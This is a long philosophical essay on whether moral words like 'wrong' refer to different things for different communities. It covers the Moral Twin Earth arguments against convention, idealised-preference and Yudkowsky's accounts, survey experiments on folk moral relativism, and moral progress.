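4. If so, a visitor from Earth who calls it "good" to kill one innocent person to save many does not contradict a native who calls it "not good".
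5. But the visitor and the native do contradict each other.
6. So Boyd's account is not correct for moral words.

The contrast with Putnam's Twin Earth helps make this persuasive. Once explorers from Earth learn that the liquid in the lakes is XYZ, they will report that "water" means XYZ there and have nothing left to dispute. But if they learned that a different property had shaped the natives' use of "good", they would still want to argue about whether to kill the innocent person.

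Väyrynen replies that the story ignores part of Boyd's theory, which says that people can refer to goodness only if they can get better at finding out what is good. If both communities' views would converge after further reasoning without bias or accident, the same property was very probably guiding both of them all along, and Boyd can say that they disagree about it. If their views would never converge, at least one community is failing to approach the truth about goodness, and something must explain the failure. Its word may have a different role after all, its original beliefs may have been too far from the truth, or its methods of reasoning may be unreliable. Väyrynen thinks that any of these explanations would make it unclear whether both communities are talking about goodness.

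### The same argument against the three accounts

Horgan and Timmons's recipe works against any theory on which moral words get their reference from something that varies between communities. To apply it to the convention account, we only need two planets with different rules. Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, describes a planet where conformity to socially accepted rules regulates the use of "right", and supposes that the promotion of pleasure regulates it here. He adds that such cases already exist on Earth, where different communities apply moral words by different criteria.

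Suppose that people on one planet would desire to desire equality if they could fully imagine it, and that people on the other would desire to desire a strict hierarchy. On Lewis's version of the idealised-preference account, "Equality is good" could be true when said on the first planet and "Equality is not good" true when said on the second. Firth and Smith avoid this result because they make everybody's words refer to the responses of the same idealised judges.

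In 2009 Horgan and Timmons applied the argument to Jackson's theory, which ties the reference of moral words to our shared moral beliefs in their mature form. They complained that the theory is "objectionably human-centred", a phrase quoted in Elliott and Isserow's *Moral Kombat*. If humans' shared beliefs define the concept of rightness, then creatures with different shared beliefs don't have the concept, and we can neither agree nor disagree with them about what is right. Yudkowsky's account is open to the same complaint if "right" refers to a standard that only human minds embody.

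Defenders of these accounts can use only part of Väyrynen's reply. If the two communities' views would converge, we can reasonably say that they share a standard. If their views would not converge, Väyrynen assumes that at least one community is failing to approach the truth about goodness. Lewis can't assume this, because on his theory no truth about goodness exists apart from the communities' dispositions, and each community may be getting steadily closer to the truth fixed by its own.

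### Bob and Sally

Chappell raised the objection against Yudkowsky with an ordinary dispute in which Bob says "Abortion is wrong" and Sally replies "No, it isn't". On Yudkowsky's account, Chappell wrote, what Bob said is true if and only if Bob's own moral norms prohibit abortion. If they do, Sally has nothing to dispute. Since people do disagree about morality, Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky must have been analysing something else.

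Yudkowsky refused to suppose that Bob's norms prohibit abortion, because Bob can't just look up what they imply. He compared Bob's morality to a simple computing machine with six internal states and two symbols, which prints about 4.6 × 10<sup>1439</sup> ones before it stops. Someone could know exactly how the machine was built and still have no idea what it would print. Bob doesn't even know how his own morality is built, so he can sincerely say that abortion is wrong and be mistaken.

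This answers only half of the objection. Bob could be wrong about his own standard, but Sally may have no interest in that standard. Yudkowsky therefore adds that people can disagree only if they are talking about the same thing, and he imagines how an unusually sophisticated Bob and Sally might check that they are. Each believes that most humans would come to share his or her view after learning the same facts and hearing the same arguments. They admit that neither of them can fully inspect the standard they are using, so they presume that their standards are alike enough to give the same answer about abortion, and they conclude that one of them is mistaken. They also accept that the presumption could be false, in which case they would only think that they disagreed.

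Ordinary indexicals allow similar disagreements. Dreier points out that when one person says "It's here" and another says "It's not here", they can disagree from different spots, as long as the conversation establishes an area that includes them both. On Yudkowsky's view, Bob and Sally can disagree if "wrong" has a reference that covers them both.

This explains well why Bob and Sally argue as if they disagreed. But it also means that whether they really disagree depends on their psychology, and their standards may differ, as Ana's and Ben's did over whether family or fairness comes first. If Bob and Sally are still arguing after twenty years, when both know all the relevant facts and arguments, it becomes more likely that their standards differ on the very question they are arguing about. Yudkowsky's account then implies that they probably don't disagree, though most people would call this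 the deepest kind of moral disagreement.

Yudkowsky objected that Chappell should not have treated the existence of moral disagreement as beyond question. That is fair, since we might be wrong about which disputes are real. But Yudkowsky also believes that moral disagreement exists. His example of two minds with nothing to disagree about is a machine that maximises paperclips and one that maximises pencils.

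### The baby-eating aliens

Yudkowsky also denies that we have a moral disagreement with the aliens who eat their own children in his story *Three Worlds Collide*, since he thinks "morality" is a mistranslation of their word. In the comments on *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, a forum post, he wrote that if somebody corrected the translation, neither side would dispute the other's claims about morality or about "babyeating", and both would accept that they find different considerations compelling.

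The critic who asked whether Spaniards also had a different subject matter applied the same argument to slavery. A slaveholder could say that morality is about the proper relationship between the races, and that abolitionists are talking about something else, called abolitionism. He could add that abolitionists would agree with him about what is moral if the word were translated correctly. Nobody would accept this argument, so Yudkowsky needs a test to distinguish mistranslations from moral disagreements.

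One possible test comes from the philosopher R. M. Hare, whose work inspired Horgan and Timmons. Suppose people in one culture think it wrong not to fight for their country, and people in another think it wrong to fight. Hare says we translate both groups' words as "wrong" because both groups use them to condemn acts. If the aliens use their word to praise parents who eat their children and condemn parents who don't, it passes this test, and we disagree with them.

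But what a word refers to must also depend partly on what people apply it to. Elliott and Isserow imagine visitors who call an act "right" only if it involves vigorous exercise, and who say that regularly doing what is "obligatory" helps people lose fat and live longer. These visitors seem to be talking about fitness. The baby-eaters are harder to classify than the visitors or the abolitionists, because they use their word much as we use "right" but apply it to something we find horrifying. Yudkowsky is entitled to say that their word has a different reference, but he can't show this merely by saying that morality is about saving babies, because the slaveholder could argue in the same way.

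### Accepting that some disputes are not disagreements

Perhaps we should accept that people with different standards sometimes talk past each other. In one of Elliott and Isserow's examples, Kano seems to say that it is fine to torture puppies for fun, and Sonya is horrified until she learns that "torture" means "play with" in his language, which leaves them nothing to argue about. If moral disputes between distant societies were like this, people could resolve them by translating each other's words correctly.

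Eklund shows why a dictionary might not be enough. He imagines a community whose words "good", "right" and "ought" have the same role as ours in deciding what to do but apply to different acts. Let "ought\*" stand for their version of "ought". Suppose they are about to sacrifice an innocent child for the greater good.

We tell them that they ought not to do it. They agree that they ought not to, in our sense, but point out that they ought\* to. We answer that what they ought\* to do is not what they really ought to do. They agree, and add that what we ought to do is not what we really ought\* to do. Everything they have said is true, and they have understood us, but as the child dies we may still feel that they have missed something.

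If we ask whether people should act on "ought" or "ought\*", the answer is trivially "ought", because "should" is our word. When people who use "ought\*" ask the question in their own language, the answer is trivially "ought\*". Anyone who thinks there is a further question seems to have to accept that nobody can state it.

Eklund uses an example about food to argue that it doesn't help to ask which of the two words picks out the more fundamental property. Suppose everything one community finds tasty contains the same chemical, while the things another community finds tasty have nothing so simple in common. The first community's "tasty" may pick out a more fundamental property, but that doesn't mean the community has better taste.

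Eklund says that if there is no further question, it is complacent to go on caring about what we ought to do as much as we did before. He thinks it more reasonable to conclude that such questions matter less than we supposed, since the other community can defend "ought\*" in every way that we can defend "ought".

A defender of the convention account can avoid some of this by limiting her theory to moral words. She can say that slavery is wrong by one society's morality and not by another's, and then ask which morality people ought to follow, all things considered. The slaveholder and the abolitionist can disagree about that, though she needs a separate theory of this "ought". Yudkowsky doesn't have this option, because he intends his "should" to be the word we use when we finally decide what to do.

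He might reply that human standards are so similar that the problem rarely arises. If "ought" and every alternative to it forbid slavery, it doesn't much matter which one we use. Eklund thinks this reply gives up the original theory. Someone who says that the important acts are those on which all the alternatives agree no longer thinks that the reference of our own word matters most.

### Conflict without contradiction

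Two people can be in conflict even if what they say is compatible. The philosopher C. L. Stevenson imagined two friends planning an evening. One proposes a film, and the other proposes a concert instead. Neither has stated a fact, but they disagree about what to do. Bob and Sally might likewise make compatible statements about their own standards while expressing opposed attitudes to abortion.

Dreier thinks that an indexical relativist can say this as easily as an expressivist can, but that neither has explained which differences in people's states of mind count as disagreements. Suppose we invented a rule that let a person say "It is throbby in here" whenever she had a headache. If someone without a headache replied "No, it isn't", their states of mind would differ, but they would not be disagreeing.

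Dreier shows that we can't reliably identify disagreement by looking for a practical conflict, in which one person can get what she wants only if the other doesn't. Suppose you and Dreier both have headaches, and there is one dose of painkiller left. You think people ought to endure pain without drugs, and he thinks they ought to take them. You disagree, but there is no practical conflict, since you will gladly leave him the painkiller. If you both thought that each person ought to grab the painkiller for himself, you would agree but have a practical conflict, since there is only one dose.

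Dreier's own tentative proposal starts from incoherent preferences. Someone may prefer taking the last dumpling to leaving it, and also prefer being polite to being rude. When she realises that taking it would be rude, she has to change one of these preferences. Dreier suggests that two people disagree if one of them could not add the other's attitude to her own without changing her mind about something. He admits that he has no satisfying explanation of why preferences need to be coherent.

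The proposal works for Bob and Sally if their moral judgements express preferences about what people do. It therefore helps accounts that closely connect a speaker's moral words with what the speaker cares about, including Yudkowsky's and most versions of the idealised-preference account. It helps the convention account less, because a woman who despises her society's rules can accurately report that they forbid something without expressing any attitude that could conflict with a foreigner's. A convention theorist has to add that people who call an act wrong usually endorse the rules they are applying, as Harman does for inner judgements.

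David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell (2013) argue that disputes between people with different standards can be about how to use a word. Suppose two councillors who know everything about chess disagree about whether it is a sport. If the council gives money only to sports clubs, they have good reason to argue, even if each is using "sport" correctly in his own sense, because the outcome could decide whether chess clubs get money. People also have reason to argue over how to use "wrong", because they punish and avoid what they call wrong.

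All three accounts can use this explanation, and it probably fits some real disputes, such as those over whether a practice counts as torture, but it fits others badly. Elliott and Isserow, who don't reject the explanation in general, describe a dispute in which Sonya says that giving to charity is obligatory and Kano, who comes from another world, says that it isn't. Sonya cares that Kano doesn't see how important it is to give, and doesn't much care which sounds people in Kano's world attach to which meanings. Another difficulty is that if Bob and Sally's standards differ, they may also mean different things by the first "ought" in the question of how people ought to use "ought".

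In *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms*, Geirsson (2014) rejects the premise that people whose words refer to different things can't genuinely disagree. The argument relies on the difference between what a word refers to and what a speaker uses it to refer to. At a party, someone may ask about "the man drinking a martini" when the man she means has water in his glass, and her friends can still discuss him. Similarly, an Earthling on Putnam's Twin Earth can look at a lake and say that the water is clean. A native can disagree with her about that lake, even though the Earthling's word "water" refers to H2O and the lake contains XYZ. They might argue about how to share the groundwater and find a brilliant solution, which would be just as good if they later learned that their words had different references.

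His examples refute that premise, but they don't transfer easily to moral words. The Earthling and the native can point at the lake, and Bob and Sally can identify the same abortion, but to disagree, Bob and Sally must also be saying opposite things about it. If Bob's "wrong" refers to one property and Sally's to another, we still have to explain which property they are both using the word to talk about. Geirsson adds that words with different references can share much of their meaning, just as "water" on both planets means a clear, drinkable liquid. This could help if the shared meaning of "wrong" included its role in guiding action, but then that role would explain most of the disagreement.

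Elliott and Isserow give the most detailed explanation of how people might disagree in their beliefs without contradicting each other. Their model is another misunderstanding between Sonya and Kano. Kano says it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun, but in his language "conscious" means "able to speak". Although he and Sonya have misunderstood each other, they still disagree, because his view implies that it is fine to torture people for fun, and people are both conscious and able to speak.

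Elliott and Isserow then return to the argument about charity and assume that Sonya and Kano are both telling the truth, because their words refer to different properties. Sonya also believes that people usually have especially weighty reasons, apart from self-interest, to give, and that they usually ought to give, all things considered. Kano denies both claims. Elliott and Isserow argue that neither claim requires moral concepts, so Sonya and Kano can understand them in the same way and disagree about them.

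This is a good defence of Jackson, and a convention theorist could use it too. The slaveholder and the abolitionist may say compatible things about their societies' rules and still disagree about whether there are weighty reasons to free the slaves. But the defence works only if they mean the same thing by "reason" and by "ought, all things considered", and those are the words Eklund raised his problem about. Anyone who thinks each speaker's standard also fixes what those words refer to can't use the defence. Yudkowsky seems to think this, so he can't use it unless Sonya and Kano already share a standard.

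### Intuitions about other planets, and the alien nurse

Janice Dowell (2016) questions whether Moral Twin Earth gives us any evidence. In Putnam's story, we use our own word "water" to judge whether XYZ is water, which competent speakers of English should be good at. In Moral Twin Earth, we have to judge whether speakers of an imaginary language mean the same as we do, and whether they disagree with us. Dowell argues that knowing English does not make anyone reliable about this.

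Her reply can defend all three accounts against stories about other planets, but it defends them much less well against Chappell, because Bob and Sally both speak English and may have lived in the same street all their lives.

Sinhababu, in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, grants Dowell's point for the sake of argument and replaces the speakers on two planets with a single speaker. In the example, you wake up and an alien nurse tells you that your spaceship has crashed. You come from one of two nearly identical planets, but she doesn't know which. She asks you about the footbridge dilemma, and you answer that pushing the man in front of the trolley is clearly wrong.

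The nurse explains that everyone on D-Earth would agree with you, because treating people as ends in themselves has regulated moral concepts there. On C-Earth, total happiness has regulated them, and everyone there would push the man. Later she tells you that your ship came from C-Earth. Your moral judgement must have been different before the crash damaged your brain.

If Boyd's causal account is correct, you should conclude from this news that it is right to push the man. Sinhababu thinks that you would not. By contrast, you would agree that water is XYZ if you learned that the crash had scrambled your knowledge of chemistry and that people at home used "water" for XYZ. For anyone who finds C-Earth's view plausible, he suggests imagining a planet where the property that regulates "right" makes the word apply to killing strangers. Learning that you came from there would not persuade you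 that killing strangers is right.

We can ask the same about the other accounts. Suppose the nurse tells you that the rules of your home planet permit slavery. It would be strange to infer that slavery isn't wrong. Making "wrong" rigid doesn't help, because the nurse is telling you what your society's rules actually are, not what they could have been.

The idealised-preferences view does somewhat better. If you had a reliable forecast that you would favour pushing the man after learning all the facts and thinking for many years, you might take this as evidence that there is a good argument for pushing him. But if the forecast was that you would favour killing strangers, you would probably conclude that your thinking was going to go wrong. Someone who holds that your idealised preferences determine what is right has to say that this conclusion would be mistaken.

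The nurse case is more awkward for Yudkowsky. If your "right" refers to the standard you have now, news about C-Earth is irrelevant, which seems correct, but then you and the people of C-Earth may have nothing to disagree about. If it still refers to the standard you shared with them before the crash, you can disagree with them, but you should conclude that you are the one who is mistaken. Yudkowsky has said that he would take a pill to repair brain damage that had made him unable to care about others. He would be much less likely to take one because he learned that brain damage had made him care about them.

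In Sinhababu's other case, you expected your society to become steadily less sexist and racist, but politicians have begun winning elections by promising the opposite. You start to wonder whether, over the whole of history, gender, class and race will have had more influence on people's moral concepts than happiness or respect for persons. If so, a causal theory would imply that sexism and racism are right. Sinhababu says that he would start to believe that water is XYZ if he learned that XYZ regulated the word "water", but that he would not start to believe that racism is right.

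Neither case involves a second speaker, so theories about conflicting attitudes or how to use words don't help with them. If Sinhababu is right, the basic fault in these accounts is that they give moral claims the wrong truth conditions. One result is that two people who seem to contradict each other can both be speaking truly.

### Letting the role of a word fix its reference

We could avoid these problems if a moral word's reference were determined by what people use it for. Eklund describes a theory of this kind by Ralph Wedgwood. Wedgwood considers a word governed by a single rule, that anyone who accepts that doing A is "better" for her than doing B is committed to preferring A. He proposes that the word refers to whatever relation between the options makes that preference correct. Every word that follows this rule then has the same reference, whatever the history or customs of its users.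 The visitor to Moral Twin Earth and the native therefore contradict each other, and neither can learn what is right by finding out which planet they come from.

The theory works only if some preferences are correct. Wedgwood says that a preference is correct if it fits the goal of practical reasoning, but it remains to be shown that practical reasoning has a goal and what that goal is. Smith could combine this with his own account by saying that a preference is correct if all fully rational agents would share it. If their preferences would not converge, the word would refer to nothing. Lewis can't accept that definition, because on his account what is valuable depends on the dispositions of the speaker and people like the speaker.

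Sayre-McCord also tries to secure a common reference. He compares moral words to words for natural kinds, but he thinks moral theory, not science, determines which things belong to the same kind. Two people can mean the same by "right" even if very different natural features influence how they use it, provided those features belong to the same moral kind. This works well if one moral theory is best for everybody, but if each community's own standard decides which theory is best, people from different communities may again refer to different things by "right".

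Yudkowsky has to reject the idea that a word's role fixes its reference. A machine that maximises paperclips could have a word that guides its choices just as "should" guides ours, but he insists that the machine would not be using that word to talk about what it should do. The convention account is also incompatible with the idea. If role fixed reference, the slaveholder's "wrong" would refer to the same thing as the abolitionist's, whatever the rules of the slaveholder's society were.

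## What ordinary speakers take moral words to mean

Dreier treats his disagreement with Alastair about Iraq as data, and Chappell thinks Bob and Sally plainly disagree about abortion. Both rely on their own sense of what competent speakers would say. Psychologists and philosophers have also asked ordinary speakers, usually by describing two people who take opposite sides on a moral question and asking whether both could be right.

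### Can both be right?

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about facts, morality, social conventions and taste. The students said how strongly they agreed with each statement and whether it was true, false or an opinion. For each student, the experimenter then picked five statements on which she had a firm view and told her that someone else firmly held the opposite view. She could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that perhaps neither of them was, or that she might be mistaken herself.

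Goodwin and Darley combined the answers into a score. A statement scored 3 if the student called it true or false and thought one of the two people was mistaken, and 1 if she called it an opinion and thought neither person need be mistaken. In a second experiment, with 76 participants, they replaced the question about truth and opinion with one about whether there could be a correct answer.

| Kind of statement | Average score, first experiment | Average score, second experiment |
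|---|---|---|
| Fact | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Morality | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Social convention | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | 1.34 | 1.43 |

Participants treated moral statements almost like facts. In the second experiment, 70% of the responses about morality (not 70% of participants) got the top score. But the procedure favoured high scores, because the experimenters had chosen statements that people already felt strongly about.

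The answers also depended heavily on the topic. In the second experiment, 83% said there could be a correct answer about whether it is wrong to rob a bank to pay for a holiday, but only 17% said so about assisted death. Only nine of the 76 participants gave the same answer for all eight moral statements. People who based their morality on God tended to score higher, especially if they doubted that there could be right and wrong without God.

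As many people thought there could be a correct answer about driving on the wrong side of the road round a blind corner as about robbing a bank. Few of them can have believed that the correct side of the road does not depend on human agreement, so their answer about this convention is particularly hard to interpret.

### Classmates, Mamilons and Pentars

In *Folk Moral Relativism*, Sarkissian, Park and colleagues suspected that people had said one side in a moral disagreement must be mistaken because they were imagining two people much like themselves. Similarly, if one person says that January is a winter month and another denies it, Americans may think one of them must be wrong until they are reminded that January falls in summer in Australia.

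The researchers asked 223 students in New York about a man who kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and a man who tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. In each case a classmate thinks the act is wrong and someone else thinks it is permissible. Depending on the version, the second person was:

- Sam, an ordinary student at the same college;
- a Mamilon, from an imaginary warrior people in the Amazon;
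- a Pentar, an extraterrestrial that has no interest in love or friendship and mainly wants there to be more equilateral pentagons.

Students rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong. The averages were 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. Students in Singapore showed the same pattern with smaller differences. When 61 students in South Carolina saw all three versions together, they still rated them differently, so they evidently did not think that doing so was a mistake.

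In another version, the researchers made the killer and the stabber Algerian instead of American. This had no overall effect, which suggests that participants cared about who made the judgement, not where the act took place. Participants were also much less lenient about factual disagreements. When a classmate and a Mamilon disagreed about whether pasta grows on trees or whether Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter, the average was 5.5, compared with 3.3 for moral offences such as robbing the Red Cross to pay for a holiday.

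### Disagreement without a mistake

The usual objection to relativism assumes that when two people disagree about morality, at least one is mistaken. Khoo and Knobe, in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, tested whether ordinary speakers accept this. In their story, Sam says that Dylan did nothing morally wrong by stabbing a passer-by, and Jim, who has been listening, says that the stabbing was morally wrong. In other versions, an Amazonian or an extraterrestrial takes Sam's place. Khoo and Knobe asked some of their 521 participants whether at least one of the two must be incorrect, and others whether the two disagree.

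| Who defends the stabbing | "At least one must be incorrect" (1 to 7) | "They disagree" (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| A student from Jim's culture | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| A member of an Amazonian tribe | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| An extraterrestrial | 4.2 | 5.8 |

Participants were almost as sure that Jim disagreed with the extraterrestrial as that he disagreed with Sam, but much less sure that one of them was incorrect. In an experiment with 248 other people, Khoo and Knobe got similar results when they asked whether it was appropriate for Jim to reply "No". In a third experiment, with 299 people, the gap between answers to the two questions appeared for the stabbing but not for Napoleon's helicopter.

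If people can disagree when neither is mistaken, the disagreement between an abolitionist and a slaveholder does not refute a theory on which both speak truly. *Theory-Indexed Moral Contextualism* (Suarez 2021) uses these results against the Moral Twin Earth argument. Suarez imagines natives who call an act good if it accumulates nitrogen, and says that they and we could both be right. But the original natives were nearly human, and when both speakers came from the same culture, participants usually said that one of them must be mistaken. The results are therefore little help with Bob and Sally.

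On Khoo and Knobe's account, someone who asserts something proposes that everyone in the conversation take it for granted. Someone who makes a moral claim also proposes which norms to use in the conversation, and Jim and the extraterrestrial disagree because their proposals are incompatible. If neither gives way, it may be unsettled which norms apply, and then neither claim is true or false. This would be a strange result in the abolitionist's case, because a slaveholder could stop her from speaking truly just by refusing to give way.

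It is also possible that participants said the two disagreed simply because one said "wrong" and the other "not wrong". Khoo and Knobe observe that if someone in Australia says "It's raining here" and someone in Boston says "It's not raining here", we would not ordinarily say they disagree. Putting that case to their participants would have been a useful check, but they did not do so.

### Beebe's indexical explanation

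Beebe (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Folk Indexical Moral Relativism*, argues that most of these questions measure whether people think two opposing judgements can both be true, not whether they believe in objective moral truth. If two Americans disagree about which side of the road to drive on, one of them is mistaken, but only because of a convention. A cultural relativist would likewise say that one of the two classmates must be wrong about the stabbing.

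He thinks the pattern of answers is what we should expect if moral words are indexicals whose content depends on the moral standards in place where people use them. Speakers who share the relevant standards contradict each other, and speakers who don't may both be right. The main alternatives fit less well:

- If "wrong" picked out the same property for everyone, one speaker would have to be mistaken even when the other was a Pentar.
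- If "wrong" only reported the speaker's disapproval, neither classmate would have to be mistaken.
- On what Kölbel calls genuine relativism, participants should judge both statements by their own standard. Their own cultures clearly condemn stabbing passers-by, so they should say that the Pentar is mistaken.

Thomas Pölzler and Beebe had both criticised the earlier questions, and in 2018 Jennifer Cole Wright, one of Sarkissian's co-authors, introduced better ones. Beebe reports that Wright asked people whether the wrongness of an act depends on each individual's attitudes, on the community's, or on something about the act itself, whatever anyone thinks. Her examples included selling children on the internet, adultery and helping people in need. 78% of participants gave the last answer, the objectivist one, for some issues but not others. When asked separately whether both sides of a disagreement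 could be correct, 85% gave a mixture of answers.

Wright concludes that people are pluralists, who regard some moral issues as objective and others as not. Beebe replies that this only describes participants' answers and does not explain what moral words mean. But he also calls her first question the best direct measure of objectivism in print, and its results are a problem for his theory. The objectivist answer was that anyone who made the opposite claim would be mistaken, and most participants chose it for at least some issues. On Beebe's theory, however, people whose standards differ from the speaker's could make the opposite claim without being mistaken.

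Another difficulty is that people are more willing to say both sides could be correct when their own opinion is weak. Beebe and his colleagues found this in the United States, China, Poland and Ecuador. Beebe's explanation is that someone with a weak opinion is more easily led to doubt which standards are in place. But how strongly we feel about a place doesn't change how we understand "here". A simpler explanation is that people who are unsure who is right don't like to say somebody must be wrong.

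### Tolerance, uncertainty and confusion

People might also say that both sides could be right to be polite about another culture, or because they think both sides have good reasons. Sarkissian and colleagues tested the second explanation with 90 students. Some rated whether at least one person's belief must be incorrect, and others rated whether at least one person must lack a good reason for their belief.

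| Subject of the dispute with a Mamilon | "At least one must be incorrect" (1 to 7) | "At least one must lack good reason" (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral offences | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Pasta and Napoleon | 4.7 | 3.0 |

Participants clearly distinguished being correct from having good reasons, since their answers went in opposite directions. But 4.7 is a surprisingly low rating for the claim that somebody must be incorrect about whether pasta grows on trees. Participants may have been reluctant to call anyone incorrect, or they may have misunderstood the question, and either would affect their moral answers too. Earlier studies also found that people who gave relativist answers tended to be more tolerant of opposite opinions.

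Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, challenged the results about extraterrestrials. Among other changes to the design, they varied whether the alien could understand the harmful act, and they found high rates of objectivism. A student who learns that Pentars care nothing for love or friendship may wonder whether a Pentar knows what stabbing does to a person. If so, her answer may excuse the Pentar's ignorance, or reflect doubt that it is talking about morality at all. This is the most serious challenge to Beebe's explanation of the Pentar results, though Mamilons presumably do know what stabbing does.

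Many participants may have had no settled view to report. In the first study of Mamilons and Pentars, the standard deviation of the students' ratings (how far they spread around the average) was slightly over 2 in each version. It would have been exactly 2 if the ratings had been spread evenly across all seven points, so an average near the middle does not show that most students held a moderate opinion. In *Aspects of Folk Morality*, Sarkissian describes ordinary people's commitments as "woolier" than most philosophers have assumed.

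Evidence from children also counts against a rule that people learn with the word. *Children's developing metaethical judgments* describes an experiment with 136 children aged four, six and nine. Only the nine-year-olds were more willing to say that both sides of a disagreement could be right when one side was an extraterrestrial. Much younger children can already use "wrong" to condemn hitting. Younger children may find it hard to imagine an alien's standards, but it is also possible that people learn to make allowances for aliens separately from learning the word.

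The studies are hard to compare because researchers have used terms inconsistently. Moss (2025) notes that they have used "realism", "absolutism" and "objectivism" for the same position, and the same term for different positions. Participants filling in a brief questionnaire probably did not distinguish these positions more carefully than the researchers did.

### Culture or species

If "wrong" refers to the rules of the speaker's society, ratings should fall between Sam and the Mamilon and then stay level, since Mamilons and Pentars both live by rules that differ from ours. If it refers to a standard that all human beings share, ratings should stay level between Sam and the Mamilon and fall for the Pentar. The average ratings fit neither prediction, because they fell at both steps. In the New York study they fell by 1.0 from Sam to the Mamilon and by 1.2 from the Mamilon to the Pentar. In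 Khoo and Knobe's larger experiment they fell by 0.7 and then by 0.5.

We might expect a gradual fall on Lewis's version of the idealised-preference account, where "we" includes people with similar dispositions. It also fits Yudkowsky's suggestion that people who argue presume they share a standard, because this presumption becomes less plausible the stranger the other speaker is. But the same averages could come from a mixture of people, some who draw the line at culture, some at species and some nowhere. Individual ratings from the students who saw all three versions could have helped to separate these groups, but Sarkissian and colleagues reported only the averages.

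The Pentars are much like Yudkowsky's paperclip machine. He can easily explain why participants did not think one side must be mistaken, since on his view a Pentar that calls a murder "permissible" is not talking about what is permissible. But he also thinks we have no moral disagreement with such a creature, whereas Khoo and Knobe's participants firmly said that Jim and the extraterrestrial disagreed.

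Firth and Smith hold that the idealised judges are the same for everyone, so they have to say that one side is mistaken even when the other is a Pentar. The results of Sousa and colleagues fit their view better than the earlier results do. These experiments are otherwise a poor test of the idealised-preference account, because the stories left out what the Mamilon would think if he knew more.

### How much a theory must respect these answers

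Khoo and Knobe point out that people's answers can be evidence of how they understand a word even when the answers are false. Suppose one person says that the speed of light "here" is 186,000 miles per second, and someone in a different place says that it isn't. If researchers ask whether both could be right, a person who knows no physics might say yes. She would be mistaken about light, but her answer would help to show how she understands "here".

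This reasoning requires us to know which part of an answer comes from understanding the word and which comes from other beliefs. A student who says that a Mamilon could be right about murder may be applying an indexical rule, or she may have learned at school that nobody should judge other cultures. Dowell's doubt about Moral Twin Earth also applies here, because knowing English does not make a student an expert on what a Pentar means by "permissible".

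How much speakers' answers matter also depends on what a theory claims. If Beebe is right that "wrong" is an indexical like "I", competent speakers should be able to apply the rule for what it refers to, and their answers are among the best evidence. Someone who claims only that conventions, idealised preferences or human cognition fix the reference of "wrong" can allow that speakers have never noticed this. English speakers in 1750 might have said that "water" referred to the same liquid on Earth and Twin Earth, and on Putnam's view they would have been mistaken.

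However, Putnam's argument relies on what speakers would say after learning the chemistry. Researchers should test each account of "wrong" in a similar way, by telling people the facts that supposedly settle the matter and asking whether they accept the result. Sinhababu's story of the alien nurse is already such a test, and researchers could give it to participants in place of the Pentars.

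## Moral error and moral progress

The change from accepting slavery to condemning it resembles an uncontrolled test of this kind. Over several centuries, people in slaveholding societies learned new facts and heard new arguments, and their descendants came to condemn what they had accepted. Nearly everyone calls this progress. To justify calling it that, an account of "wrong" has to explain what was mistaken about the earlier belief.

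A society can improve by adopting better values or by living up to the values it already has. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer (2023) suspects the second is far more common. He follows the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, who thinks people seldom discover new moral principles and more often come to understand their old ones better.

Sauer also reports that, for Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell, moral progress has included "inclusivist" shifts, in which people grant moral standing to those they had left out, and the removal of moral rules that serve no purpose. They add that people must bring the improvement about by using or improving their moral capacities. If a change in climate wiped out a disease, that would be welcome, but they would not call it moral progress. By the same reasoning, if planters had freed their slaves only because hired labour had become cheaper, the slaves would have been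 better off, but the planters would not have made moral progress.

Sauer finds this too narrow, since changes in belief and changes in people's lives nearly always go together. He also thinks we would not call it progress if everyone came to find slavery abhorrent but no slave was better off. However, the change in belief matters most for the question of what "wrong" refers to, because only a belief can be true or false.

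When people turned against slavery, they included more people in their moral concern, but that doesn't explain why including more is better. People have also stopped giving moral weight to gods, spirits and graves. We don't usually count this as decline, because we think those who worried about offending a river god were wrong about the facts. So we need a standard for whom or what people ought to include.

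### How Bob can be wrong about his own standard

In his dispute with Chappell over whether Bob's standard prohibits abortion, Yudkowsky lists several ways Bob could misjudge what his own standard implies. A slaveholder could make the same kinds of mistakes.

| Source of error | Bob on abortion | A slaveholder |
|---|---|---|
| A false belief about the facts | He thinks that fetuses are aware of the outside world. | He thinks that slaves hardly grieve when he sells their children. |
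| A bad generalisation | He is confused about consciousness, and adopts a rule about who counts as a person that he would otherwise drop. | He decides that only people who can govern themselves have rights, and doesn't notice that this excludes his infant son. |
| An influence he would disown | He no longer thinks his Christian upbringing should count, but it still tips his judgement. | He thinks profit should not affect a moral judgement, but it affects his. |
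| A false theory of what makes acts right | He thinks that God's word determines moral truth and that the Bible prohibits abortion. | He thinks that whatever the law allows is right. |

Correcting a false factual belief may change how Bob acts on his terminal values without changing the values themselves. Correcting a bad generalisation changes the values he would state. All these errors can also spread through a whole society. If every planter profits from slavery, the same interest can mislead them all, and hearing one another's opinions will do little to correct them. Yudkowsky's account can therefore explain how everyone in a society might be mistaken, which a simple convention account cannot.

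The influences that Bob would disown are the hardest to identify. Yudkowsky defers to Bob's own view of which influences are legitimate, though he notes that he and the economist Robin Hanson seem to disagree about how far to trust Bob's account of his own morals. Suppose Bob has discounted his upbringing for thirty years and abortion still horrifies him. His horror may be left over from childhood, or he may still hold a view he thought he had given up. Similarly, a slaveholder who says that profit shouldn't count may be describing his real standard or only repeating something respectable.

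### Whether the Greeks shared our standard

In the discussion of *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky distinguished moral progress in history from progress in an ideal sense. The ideal sense requires some method of working out how a person's values would develop. He told Ord that a change is progress in this sense if it follows from something already in the person's standard. If a slaveholder has always been open to the argument that a stranger's pain matters like his brother's, he makes moral progress when hearing it leads him to free his slaves, but not when he frees them because of a blow to the head.

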